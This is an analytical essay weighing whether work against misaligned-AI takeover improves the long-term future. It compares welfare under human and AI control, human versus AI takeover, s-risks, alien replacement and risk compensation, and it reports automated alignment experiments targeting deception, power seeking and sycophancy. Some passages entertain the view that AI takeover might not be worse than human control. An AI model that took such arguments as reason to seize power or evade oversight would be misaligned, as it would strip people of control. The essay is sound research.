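People in AI safety often picture a misaligned AI as a paperclip maximiser, a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Barnett replies that even such an AI might enjoy making them. Satisfying a person's wish for a luxury watch can likewise make them happier, even though the wish has no great moral importance. He also thinks developers are unlikely to end up with anything so strange, since they train AIs largely on human writing, which is full of human ideas about what is valuable.

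Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Barnett quotes, is less hopeful. He thinks people who expect to be happy with whatever our AI successors do are comparing AI to the children we raise. He says it would be just as accurate to compare it to the corporations we create, in which case the future might look like an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and doing its own version of maximising profit.

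Barnett mainly responds that a human-run economy might not contain much more welfare. He expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their resources on their own consumption. Whether the AIs doing the work were conscious would then depend on which designs produced goods most cheaply, and that would be much the same whether humans or misaligned AIs were in charge. When humans bring other conscious beings into existence today, their most common motive is to use them for something else, such as meat.

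If welfare arises only as a side effect of production, there is no obvious reason to expect more of it under humans than under misaligned AI. But the amounts could still differ, and either could be negative. One commenter on Barnett's post suggested that AIs would spend far more time producing than consuming, and that fear and stress might be useful to intelligent workers. Two systems could produce the same goods but have opposite effects on total welfare if one motivates its workers with pleasure and the other with fear.

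### Welfare on purpose

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that Barnett was focusing on the wrong source of value. Greenblatt expects almost all future value to come from people or AIs who deliberately try to create it. He thinks that only a small fraction of the available computation would go to producing goods, and that the minds doing that work would have far less welfare than minds designed to have good lives.

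A small model shows how much this changes. Let a be the share of resources that a civilisation spends on creating welfare deliberately, and let that spending produce D times as much welfare per unit as ordinary activity does. If ordinary activity produces 1 per unit, the total is

a × D + (1 − a)

With arbitrary values for a and D, the ratio between the two futures comes out as follows:

| Humans' deliberate share | AIs' deliberate share | D | r |
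|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 1,000 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 10 | 0.93 |
| 1% | 1% | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1% | 2% | 1,000 | 1.9 |

If deliberate effort produces only ten times as much welfare as ordinary activity, the small share of altruists adds little to the total, and Barnett's view is nearly right. At a thousand times, altruists produce most of the welfare, and the comparison depends on which civilisation has more of them.

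Greenblatt gives several reasons to expect more good lives in a future run by humans. Over time some people will reflect on their values, perhaps with help from much more intelligent advisers. The richest people already devote large shares of their wealth to what they describe as altruism, and he guesses that these shares will grow. Altruists might also buy resources cheaply. If 90% of people (weighted by wealth) mostly want status, they may compete for land on Earth or the most beautiful stars, neither of which requires much computation. The other 10% could then buy most of the computation and use it to create good lives.

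Barnett answered that he saw no strong reason to expect more reflection or altruism from humans than from AIs. Few humans are utilitarians, he argued, and many have moral views that would stop them from maximising welfare. Most people want to preserve wild habitats, for example, even where a data centre full of happy minds would contain more welfare. He also objected that an AI that makes itself happy adds as much welfare as one that makes another AI happy, so Greenblatt was wrong to treat selfish spending as negligible.

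Greenblatt replied that selfish spending benefits few beings unless someone also wants to create more of them. There are only about 10¹⁰ humans, so spending a galaxy's resources on them would produce very little welfare for the resources used, however rich they became. Barnett thought this supported his view, because a large population of poorer AIs might contain more welfare than a small population of rich humans. Greenblatt considered both amounts negligible compared with what a deliberate effort to create welfare could achieve. He also doubted that AIs trained by current methods would care about their own experiences rather than outcomes in the world.

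Another participant, Rohin Shah, put the case for human control in a simple model. Imagine a million sets of values that are compatible with human moral concepts, one of which is utilitarianism. Humans hold a thousand of these, including utilitarianism, and an aligned AI weights them equally, so utilitarianism gets a weight of 1/1,000. A misaligned AI draws its values at random from the million. If it holds S of them, the chance that utilitarianism is among them is S/1,000,000. Its weight would then be 1/S, so its expected weight is

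S/1,000,000 × 1/S = 1/1,000,000,

a thousand times lower. If welfare were proportional to this weight, r would be 0.001.

The result depends on treating utilitarianism as one possibility in a million. Barnett thinks that creating good experiences is a fairly simple goal that many kinds of conscious mind might arrive at, so the modest amount of utilitarianism among humans may not be unusually high. Shah accepted that his model didn't capture his full view. He was unsure how accidental it was that some humans developed utilitarianism, but suspected that pleasure, pain and empathy were part of the reason. To the extent that misaligned AIs lack these, they are less likely to become utilitarians. Barnett expects them to feel pleasure and pain, and at least to be able to model what others feel.

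Greenblatt says he cares about the preferences he would endorse after reflection, not about a simple form of total utilitarianism. He expects thoughtful humans to converge on something like his own views more than AIs would. That is a good reason for him to prefer human control, but it supports the claim about impartial welfare only if these humans converge on creating as much welfare as possible. He acknowledges that his considerations do not make a clear and strong case that an AI-run future would be worse. He meant them to show that an argument about ordinary consumption could not settle the matter.

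Human control might also be worth keeping because it leaves more options open. If people later learn that AIs would produce more welfare, they can hand over resources to them, while AIs that had seized power might never give it back. A commenter made this point to Barnett, who replied that the option is valuable only if humans would use it well. This is true, but even a modest chance that they would gives the option some value, whether or not they are utilitarians, unless the AIs in charge would be just as willing to change course.

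### Which humans?

"Human control" could mean a democracy, several competing states or one dictator. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a note by Tom Davidson for the research organisation Forethought, discusses what would happen if one person or a small group used AI to seize the world, and whether this would be worse than AI seizing it.

Davidson first compares the average human with the average AI, and expects the AI to have better values. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from bad behaviour when nobody catches them. But AI developers can monitor a system throughout its training and try to reward only good behaviour. He found the systems of early 2025 more patient, honest and selfless than humans.

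But the relevant comparison is between the AIs and humans that would actually seize power, and they may not be average. That comparison may favour the humans, because we know less about what AIs will value. Suppose moral quality is normally distributed, with humans averaging 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and AIs averaging 60 with a standard deviation of 30. If only those below 30 points seize power, the humans who do so average 26 points and the AIs 14, even though the average AI is better than the average human.

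Davidson thinks this picture makes AI takeover look worse than it is. Whether an agent seizes power depends mainly on whether it respects laws and accepts correction, and less on whether its long-term goals are good, so training could fail to make an AI accept correction while still giving it mostly good goals. He also doubts that AIs would value anything very alien to humans.

He worries that people who seize control of the world would tend to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others). They might be sadistic or want revenge, which he thinks is less likely of an AI. They might also make disastrous mistakes, for instance in dealing with threats, although a ruler who followed AI advice could avoid these. But a dictator with secure power and great wealth would have less to gain from harming people.

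His main caveat is that developers may increasingly train AI by having it complete tasks in automated environments, which rewards productivity more than kindness. An AI trained this way might waste large parts of the future, though he would still expect it to create a lot of value. Overall, he leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover, but Forethought labels the note as rough research in which it has less confidence.

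Replies to the same essay on the forum LessWrong, posted there as *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, challenge this verdict. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, thought the argument was correct only if alignment is easy. He expected developers to use more reinforcement learning that rewards results, which he thought would make alignment harder. Another commenter pointed out that this kind of training often produces goals the developers did not intend, and saw no reason to expect those goals to make sense to humans. They also considered AI takeover much more likely than human takeover to cause human extinction. Extinction is permanent, whereas even a terrible human regime might change later. Someone replied that a human ruler who didn't need other people might also kill most of them or replace them with AIs.

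Even if Davidson is right, it would not follow that preventing AI takeover is bad, because human takeover is only one of the things that might happen instead. Give a future under broad human control a value of 100, AI takeover 40 and human takeover 30. If work against misalignment lowers the probability of AI takeover and a share s of that probability goes to human takeover, the average value of what replaces it is

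100 × (1 − s) + 30 × s = 100 − 70s

This is above 40 as long as s is below about 86%, so with these numbers the work is worse than not doing it only if it leads mostly to dictatorship. But the threshold depends on how good broad human control would be.

According to another comment on the essay, alignment work makes the most difference in worlds where developers come close to succeeding. In those worlds, an AI that takes over may keep some human values and so produce a better future than the average misaligned AI would. The calculation should therefore use the r for these AIs, which may be closer to 1 than the r for a paperclip maximiser.

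### What does ignorance support?

When a commenter objected that Barnett had given no evidence that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one, he answered that it could be far better or far worse, so the best response is to suspend judgment. In his 2024 essay he had also called the value of alignment work plausibly close to neutral from a total utilitarian point of view. These conclusions differ in how they respond to new evidence. If the work is neutral, r is about 1, and modest evidence in favour of humans would make prevention valuable. Such evidence may not help if we should suspend judgment, because we would then have no justified value for r to start from.

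Ignorance alone cannot show that the two futures are equally good. Suppose someone thinks the AI-run future is equally likely to be ten times as good as the human-run one or a tenth as good. This seems even-handed. If we fix the value of the human-run future at 1, the AI-run future has an expected value of

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 5.05

and preventing takeover looks like a serious mistake. But if we fix the value of the AI-run future at 1, the same calculation gives the human-run future an expected value of 5.05, and preventing takeover looks excellent. To get a consistent answer, we have to say how much welfare each future would contain in each case, and a symmetrical feeling of uncertainty about the ratio doesn't tell us.

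The evidence is also not exactly symmetrical. We know that humans feel pleasure and pain, that some of them want to create as much welfare as possible, and that they could still hand over control later, but we know none of this about the AIs that might take over. However, those AIs may learn many human values from their training, and the humans who end up in control may be unusually bad ones. Deliberate altruism seems the most important of these considerations, because a small difference in how many agents pursue welfare could outweigh all the effects on welfare that are by-products of other goals. This is a modest reason to expect more welfare from humans, and so to put r below 1.

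The implications depend on how precise an estimate of r one can defend. If one's best guess is 0.8, the benefit falls to a fifth of the original, or 20 lives per $100 on the restricted estimate, which is still 800 times what bednets achieve. But someone who finds every value from 0.1 to 3 defensible, and has no grounds for weighting some above others, gets a range from 90 lives saved to 200 lost.

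## Is a future under human control good on balance, and what would replace it?

The comparison between human and AI control has so far assumed that a future run by humans would contain more welfare than suffering. How much this assumption matters depends on what happens after a takeover. The AIs might settle space, or they might destroy humanity and then fail to survive themselves. Riché (2025), in *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, a series of posts about alien civilisations, takes the second possibility seriously because destroying humanity requires less capability than also surviving afterwards, and because developers may train AIs not to care about their own survival. In one calculation, Riché assumes a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would settle space.

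If nothing survives, the takeover leaves a future with a value of 0, so preventing it is good only if the human-run future is good. If the AIs settle space, only the difference between the two futures counts. With arbitrary values:

| Value of the human-run future | Value of the AI-run future | Gain from preventing takeover if AIs settle space | Gain if nothing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
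| 100 | −30 | 130 | 100 |
| −10 | −30 | 20 | −10 |
| −10 | 40 | −50 | −10 |

Greaves and MacAskill say that their argument about AI would hold even if the continuation of civilisation were bad in expectation, since work on AI could still make it less bad. That case resembles the third row, where the gain depends on the AIs surviving. If a share e of takeovers leaves nothing behind, the average gain is 20 − 30e, which is positive only if e is below two-thirds. With Riché's 50%, the gain is 5.

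### The case for optimism

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) first imagine today's world spreading into space. Most people seem content with their lives, and human lives will probably improve. But for every human there are three or four farmed land animals, about thirteen farmed fish, about 10,000 wild vertebrates, and at least 100 million insects and spiders. Most small wild animals live very briefly and die painfully.

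Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the number of animals per human to fall, but they still can't tell whether total welfare would be positive. Their model gives a positive result when they weight each being by its number of neurons, and a negative one when they use the square root of that number. The square root gives far more weight to the suffering of small animals. An animal with a millionth as many neurons as a human counts for a thousandth of a human instead of a millionth. Brauner and Grosse-Holz have little confidence in the model's other assumptions, and changing those could also flip the sign.

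Their main argument concerns what future people will want. Suppose that, after careful thought, we settled on some form of altruism towards all sentient beings. Future agents might share this aim, care about something unrelated, or want the exact opposite, which seems least likely. Most human preferences about others are kind rather than cruel, and people with more time, knowledge and intelligence may reflect on their values better than we do. Those whose values drift will probably come to want things we neither like nor dislike, because there are so many such things. So if future agents have powerful tools for getting what they want, we should expect them to deliberately create much more happiness than suffering.

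This argument doesn't rule out harm as a side effect. People developed factory farming because they wanted meat, not because they wanted animals to suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think even a little concern for the victims of such side effects could have a large effect, since minds designed to be happy may contain far more welfare than other minds contain suffering. They conclude that settling space has positive expected value on a majority, though not an "overwhelming" one, of views on which total welfare matters.

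They also consider whether our descendants could find out that settling space is bad and decide against it. This option has some value, but it is limited because anyone wise and selfless enough to refrain would probably have settled space fairly well anyway, and cruel or indifferent rulers would go ahead. In a model where the value of the future has a 90% chance of falling between −0.9 and 0.9, the option adds only 0.07.

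Their firmest conclusion is about extinction from causes other than AI. Work on pandemics or nuclear war also prevents lesser catastrophes, which might leave civilisation with worse values. They roughly estimate that this benefit is half as large as the benefit of preventing extinction. Misaligned AI is more likely to cause complete extinction than a lesser catastrophe, so work on misalignment mostly lacks this benefit. For AI they rely instead on the claim that, on nearly all moral views, a future inspired by human values would be better than one run by AI with arbitrary values.

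### How human control could turn out badly

Factory farming shows that people can cause enormous suffering without wanting to. About 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz think most of these lives are probably not worth living. Meat consumption per person has grown for more than 50 years, although better substitutes could reverse this.

Digital minds might suffer on a much larger scale. A civilisation could create them to do work, run experiments or provide entertainment, and they could vastly outnumber the people in charge. We don't know how such minds would feel by default. Evolution may have made the worst pain more intense than the best pleasure, and designers would not have to copy this imbalance, but they might have no reason to check how the minds they create feel.

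Malevolent rulers could also create suffering on purpose, out of sadism or to threaten their enemies. Such rulers might be rare but still matter a great deal, because minds designed to suffer could be much worse off than neglected workers.

We can see how these concerns interact by modifying the model of deliberate welfare used to compare humans and AIs. Suppose that a unit of resources produces 1,000 units of welfare or suffering when a civilisation deliberately uses it to create either, and 1 unit of suffering when used for anything else. The last variable is how many units of happiness it takes to make up for one unit of suffering.

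| Share spent on creating happiness | Share spent on creating suffering | Happiness needed per unit of suffering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 1 | 8.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 1 | −0.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 | −1.0 |
| 1% | 0% | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 10 | −9.9 |

In the first row, altruists use ten times the resources that sadists do, and the future is good even though most activity causes suffering. In the second, the ratio is the same, but there are too few altruists to make up for the neglect. So it isn't enough to argue that few people want others to suffer. We also need to expect a reasonable number of people to put resources into making others happy.

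The last two rows reflect moral views that prioritise preventing suffering over creating happiness. With the spending in the final row, the future is bad if each unit of suffering takes more than about five units of happiness to offset. People who hold such views often reject the idea that value is simply total welfare. Someone who accepts that idea could still reach the same result by believing that the worst suffering is much more intense than the greatest happiness.

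Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that settling an empty universe is bad on strongly suffering-focused views, but they add that preventing extinction by misaligned AI is probably good even on those views, because the AI would settle space too. This is again the case in the third row of the first table, where both futures are bad and the AI's is worse.

### Axiological cluelessness

Sentience Institute, a research organisation, points out in an essay that prioritising extinction risk requires the expected value of human survival and expansion to be highly positive, not just above zero. In the 2025 preprint *Axiological Cluelessness*, Nicholas Kruus asks how confident we would have to be that the future is good.

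The standard case for preventing extinction assumes that people will have good lives for at least 100 million years, and Kruus doubts that we can predict anything about welfare so far ahead. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' political forecasts were little better than chance after five years, and some demographers think nobody should forecast population more than about 30 years ahead. Kruus also cites Karl Popper's argument that history depends on the growth of knowledge, which nobody can predict without already having the knowledge.

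Kruus distinguishes strong and weak forms of axiological cluelessness, or ignorance about how good the far future will be. On the strong form, we know nothing about this, so we have no more reason to expect a good future than an equally extreme bad one, and the expected value is zero. On the weak form, we know a little, but we are uncertain enough that we should adjust our calculations.

For the weak form, Kruus models 100 possible futures. In one, everyone has a good life, in the next 99% do, and so on until everyone has a bad life. If p is the total probability of the futures in which good lives outnumber bad ones, spread evenly over them, and the rest is spread evenly over the others, then the expected value is about

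(p − 0.5) × the number of future lives.

If the future population is large enough, very slight optimism is enough to give an expected value of 10¹⁴ good lives. With a population of 10¹⁴, everyone would have to have a good life. With 10¹⁸ people, p must be only 50.01%, and with 10²⁴ it must be only 50.00000001%.

Kruus then compares work on pandemics with the charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends, which save a year of life for about $100. The example comes from Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to remove 1% of the risk of a biological catastrophe this century. The cost per year of life is

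C ÷ (N × L × R)

where C is the $250 billion, N is the expected number of such catastrophes per century, L is the number of life-years each would cost, and R is the share of the risk removed. Millett and Snyder-Beattie set L at 10¹⁶. Under strong cluelessness, Kruus counts only the people alive today, each of whom loses 50 years, so L falls to 4 × 10¹¹.

Kruus's figures for this case contain a mistake. They match an R of 0.99, which is the share of the risk that remains, when the formula requires 0.01. This makes the costs 99 times too low. Here are the published and corrected figures, with the original costs for comparison:

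| Expected catastrophes per century | Cost per life-year if all future lives are good | Strong cluelessness, published | Strong cluelessness, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 to 0.02 | $0.13 to $0.50 | $32 to $126 | $3,100 to $12,500 |
| 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $4,500 to $12,600 | $450,000 to $1.25 million |
| 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $7,900 to $395,000 | $780,000 to $39 million |

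Kruus concludes that, under strong cluelessness, GiveWell's charities are better on five of the six estimates. After the correction, they are better on all six, by a factor of at least 31.

The mistake matters more for weak cluelessness. Kruus finds that the pandemic work beats the charities on four of the six estimates if p is just 50.1%, and so calls the case for reducing most existential risks quite robust. But with R at 0.01, the work must save an expected 3.1 × 10¹⁵ good life-years, or 31% of the total. That requires p to be about 81%, and an optimist could easily be less confident than that.

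The threshold is different for AI. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, $100 saves 100 lives from AI catastrophes if all future lives are good. If these catastrophes would leave no successor, the model gives 100 × (p − 0.5) lives, which exceeds the 0.025 lives saved by spending $100 on bednets once p is above 50.025%. If the money achieved a thousandth as much, p would have to exceed 75%, so the required optimism depends heavily on how much the work achieves.

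Strong cluelessness seems too strong. The failure of long-range forecasts shows that we can't extend trends for a million years, but the argument about preferences rests on a principle rather than a trend: agents who can choose between a happy world and a miserable one will more often choose the happy one. Kruus could reply that such principles might stop holding too. But to get back to exactly 50%, we would have to expect future agents to aim for misery as often as happiness, or side effects to cancel whatever they achieve on purpose.

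Kruus allows that preventing AI takeover could still have enormous value, but only where it prevents suffering on an astronomical scale. However, someone who knows nothing about the far future doesn't know how it would go under either humans or AI. Both futures would then have an expected value of zero, and so would the difference between them. Anyone who claims that work on AI is still valuable under strong cluelessness has to know at least that the AI-run future would be worse.

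### Could better alignment cause more suffering?

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. In *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, a post on an online forum for effective altruists, MichaelStJules (2021) asked whether AI safety work might increase s-risks overall. An AI that took over might have no interest in consciousness or suffering, and so might create very little of either. Safety work makes human survival more likely, and with it the possibility of a huge population that could suffer. It may also produce AIs that care about minds but get something important wrong.

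A commenter called steve2152, who works on AI safety, distinguished AI that tries to do what people want, AI that tries to do something vaguely related to this, and AI with a random goal. He thought the third kind was unlikely even if nobody worked on long-term safety, because every developer wants an AI that does what they ask and the obvious techniques would produce at least the second kind. He admitted that this depends on how developers build advanced AI, and that some designs might well end up with random goals, such as wanting to see nothing but white.

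He compared the problem to throwing darts. The bullseye is an AI whose goals match what people want, and it is worth many points. Other areas of the board have very negative scores and represent AIs whose goals involve minds but in the wrong way. For example, a programming error might turn "minimise suffering" into "maximise suffering". A dart that misses the board scores zero, because an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has no use for minds.

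With some arbitrary numbers, we can see how better aim could first lower the expected score and then raise it:

| Aim | Bullseye (100 points) | Bad area (−50 points) | Off the board (0 points) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very poor | 1% | 9% | 90% | −3.5 |
| Poor | 10% | 60% | 30% | −20 |
| Fair | 50% | 45% | 5% | 27.5 |
| Good | 90% | 10% | 0% | 85 |

If we start with very poor aim, a little practice makes things worse. Steve2152 answered that we will hit the board by default, so our aim is already roughly good enough for practice to help.

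MichaelStJules was not convinced that better aim would reduce s-risks, even if we were certain to hit the board. A more closely aligned AI may be more interested in sentient life and so create more of it, or allow others to. Hostile agents may also have more to gain from threatening such an AI, because it cares about beings they could hurt. The bad area's score in the table might therefore fall as we approach the bullseye. If it fell from −50 to −1,000 between the last two rows, the final expected score would be −10 instead of 85.

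Another commenter brought up "hyperexistential separation", the principle that designers should keep an AI's goals far from any that could produce an outcome worse than extinction. MichaelStJules inferred that teaching AIs human values is risky, since an AI that has learned what people want most also has the information needed to bring about what they want least. Steve2152 agreed that an AI with the full range of human values could create new s-risks, but said that safety research might discover this and recommend something else, such as AIs that only do limited tasks. MichaelStJules doubted that the research could be separated so easily from the risk, because other people could use research on human values to build the risky AIs anyway.

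They came to agree that their disagreement depended on how much safety work involves such a trade-off. Steve2152 believed that most technical research was helpful on some views and harmless on the rest, such as research into what happens when an error reverses an AI's goal. MichaelStJules believed that almost all of it could plausibly do harm. Neither offered probabilities, so the exchange shows how alignment could increase suffering but gives little reason to think that it would do so overall. Someone who prioritises suffering still has a reason to favour work that makes near misses less likely over work that merely brings AIs closer to human values.

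So although partial alignment might lead an AI to create more happiness, it also gives the AI more ways to create suffering.

### Who would settle space instead?

If humans and their AIs disappeared, another species might evolve on Earth and build a civilisation, or aliens might settle the space that humans would have used. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that such civilisations would share fewer of our values, and that this matters most to pessimists. Suppose the human-run future has a value of −1 and aliens using all of the same space would produce −2. If they took 84% of it, they would produce −1.68, so preventing human extinction would be worth 0.68 even though the human-run future is bad.

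Riché argues that aliens might be a good substitute. Under the existence neutrality hypothesis, little would be lost if no civilisation from Earth ever settled space, because other civilisations would eventually take most of the resources ours would have used and create about as much value with them.

Nobody knows how common such civilisations are. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* combined the uncertainties about how often life and intelligence arise, and found a 53% chance that we are alone in the Milky Way and a 30% chance that we are alone in the visible universe. The median number of civilisations in the Milky Way was about one, but the mean was 27 million because a few scenarios contain enormous numbers of them.

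Riché uses two later models, a conservative one by Lukas Finnveden and one by Tristan Cook that Riché considers the best available. Their results differ greatly depending on one's decision theory, or account of how choices relate to outcomes. If the universe is large enough, it may contain exact copies of us facing the same choice. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of our own act, while evidential decision theory also counts what our choice implies about our copies' choices. Evidential decision theory therefore gives more weight to universes with more copies of us, which also tend to contain more civilisations of other kinds.

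| What one's choice counts for | Resources others would take, Finnveden's model | Resources others would take, Cook's model |
|---|---|---|
| Its own effects only | less than 1% | less than 50% |
| The choices of exact copies as well | 64% | 84% |

Riché assumes that others would create 90% as much value per unit of resources as humans would. Multiplying this by 84% gives about 76%, so extinction with no successor from Earth would lose only about 24% of the value of the human-run future.

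The 84% comes from a model of how civilisations spread, but the 90% is closer to a guess. Riché chose it mainly because we know too little about aliens to say whether they would do better or worse than us. One critic objected that we can steer our own future towards the best outcomes but have no control over what aliens do. Riché answered that the claim is about how much value each civilisation would create on average, not about how much we could change. This is a fair answer, but our ignorance about aliens doesn't show that the expected ratio is near 1, just as our ignorance about AIs didn't.

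Now let the human-run future have a value of 1, and compare what preventing a takeover achieves in different cases:

| After the takeover | Value of what follows | Gain from preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing ever settles the space | 0 | 1 |
| Aliens take 84% and do 90% as well per unit | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Aliens take 84% and do 50% better per unit | 1.26 | −0.26 |
| AIs settle it and do half as well | 0.5 | 0.5 |
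| AIs settle it and create nothing of value | 0 | 1 |

On Riché's figures, the possibility that aliens would replace us cuts the benefit of preventing an extinction with no successor by about three-quarters. This would matter when choosing between similar projects, but it is small beside the other uncertainties. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of a trillion lives per $100 would fall to about 240 billion. Their restricted estimate leaves out space settlement, so aliens would hardly affect it. The possibility of replacement makes preventing extinction harmful only if the aliens would do enough better than us to make up for the resources they fail to reach, or if the human-run future is bad and theirs would be less bad.

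An AI that settles space also takes resources that aliens might have used well. In the table, the future is worse if AIs survive and do half as well as humans than if they destroy themselves along with humanity. Riché therefore gives lower priority to preventing extinction as such, and higher priority to ensuring that any civilisation that spreads from Earth is aligned.

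## Does work against misalignment lower the risk without raising others?

Even if misaligned AI would make the future much worse, work against misalignment may lack implementation robustness, because it could backfire or raise other risks. Whether it does depends on whether the techniques work and on how companies, governments and malicious people would respond to them.

### What alignment work achieves today

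Researchers can measure some effects of alignment work on current systems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do this work. They chose ten kinds of language model misbehaviour, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a way of training the problem out of a small open model. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents could not copy answers from a stronger model. They saw their scores on three to five public tests, but not on a hidden test.

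On all ten problems, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held in conversations where another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers worked on seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each of their ideas. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison somewhat favoured the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

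In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model slightly more capable than itself. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit. The released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

As a side effect, the models' scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but the test could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, so it could rule out a collapse in ability but not a moderate loss.

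The choice of tests also mattered. When the agents optimised for a single test of whether a model obeys instructions hidden in its data, they closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score. On two other tests of the same problem, the gap grew by 12% on one and shrank by 2% on the other. Optimising for a single test of harmful requests also rewarded models for refusing harmless ones.

These results are good evidence that alignment work can change how current models behave, but much weaker evidence about takeover by superhuman systems. Chen and colleagues could study these ten problems because people already knew what the bad behaviour looked like and how to score it. They did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also worry that some failures may appear only when an AI works for days, which would make experiments slow and might let capabilities improve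 faster than alignment.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a more serious problem. Some alignment research requires judgements that humans find hard to check. If AI agents do this research, it may contain systematic errors that neither they nor humans notice, even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Developers would then be confident that they had aligned the next system when they had not.

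### Could it speed up AI development?

Customers want AI that does what they ask, so making a model more aligned often makes it more useful. If that brings in more revenue, the developer can spend more on building the next model, and everyone has less time to prepare.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models part of this process. Firms that build products on someone else's AI bear some of the costs of its errors, so they will pay more for access to a safer system. This gives the provider a reason to invest in safety, but it also means that safety can raise the provider's income. The paper covers fairly minor errors, not takeover. It suggests that companies will do some kinds of safety work without donations. Where that is true, a donation changes little, so it brings less benefit and also causes less of the harm that comes from speeding up AI.

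Safety research can also be hard to distinguish from capabilities research. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared scores across dozens of models and found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capabilities and with the computing power used in training. A project could therefore appear to improve safety when it has mainly made a model more capable.

A capability gain isn't necessarily bad if it goes to a careful developer. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* suggests that a more capable developer may spend more on safety, because further progress becomes less valuable to it. But the post says this effect is weaker in practice because advances soon spread to other companies, for instance when staff change jobs. The careful developer then loses much of its lead, while AI as a whole has become more capable.

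### Complacency

When an activity becomes safer, people may take more risks with it, which economists call risk compensation. The forum post *Notes on risk compensation* gives the example of flying. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, so there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

The post applies this to a company deciding how capable an AI to release. Let C be the AI's capability and S the amount of safety work that other people have done. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. The company gets a value of 0 from a catastrophe and C + k otherwise, where k is how much better it considers life without AI than a catastrophe. It therefore chooses C to maximise

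(C + k) × e^(−C/S)

The best choice is C = S − k, or no AI at all if S is below k. If k is 0, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is always 37%, because the company uses all the extra safety to release more capable AI. If k is positive, safety work can make a catastrophe more likely. This changes if something limits how capable the AI can be, such as the available technology. With k = 1:

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen if there is no limit | Chance of no catastrophe | Capability chosen if the limit is 3 | Chance of no catastrophe |
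|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

Once the company reaches the limit, it can't respond to more safety work by releasing more capable AI, so the work reduces the risk.

One commenter argued that AI companies are probably in this position already, because they show little "meaningful restraint". If they are going as fast as they can, safety work cannot make them less cautious. The post's writer agreed that restraint is currently weak but thought there was a good chance this would change, since future systems may bring far greater benefits and dangers. The commenter also pointed out that much technical work helps people agree on how large the risks are, which makes it less likely that one unusually optimistic developer will go ahead when the others would not.

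So safety work is more likely to cause complacency if companies are cautious than if they are reckless. The danger is greater if they overestimate how safe their AI is. In the model without a limit, a company that thinks S is 10 when it is 5 chooses a capability of 9 and has a 17% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If it had known the truth, it would have chosen 4 and had a 45% chance. The undetected errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe could cause this kind of mistake.

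### Races between developers

Competition gives companies another reason to use safety gains to build more powerful AI. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which a breakthrough makes AI safer at any given level of performance. Companies can keep performance the same and have lower risk, or accept more risk to beat their rivals. In some cases, competition cancels the whole benefit. The breakthrough can even increase total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. If companies already build the most powerful AI they can, safety improvements always reduce risk. Competition is therefore more likely to offset the benefits of safety research than to make it harmful.

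Lowering the risk might also lead firms to resume a race they had stopped out of fear. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a shared risk of disaster. The firms can keep racing forever only if the risk is low. Whether safety work would then increase the total risk depends on how much faster the firms go and how much safer each step becomes.

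Some alignment work could make AI races less dangerous. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people competed in a simulated race in which they repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. Falling behind led them to make unsafe choices. The game was far simpler than the AI industry, and the players who took risks faced the consequences themselves. But the result is consistent with the concern in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that firms may lose ground to competitors if they invest heavily in reducing risk. Cheaper safety techniques would reduce this disadvantage, so fewer companies would have to give up safety to keep up with competitors.

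### Does alignment help people misuse AI?

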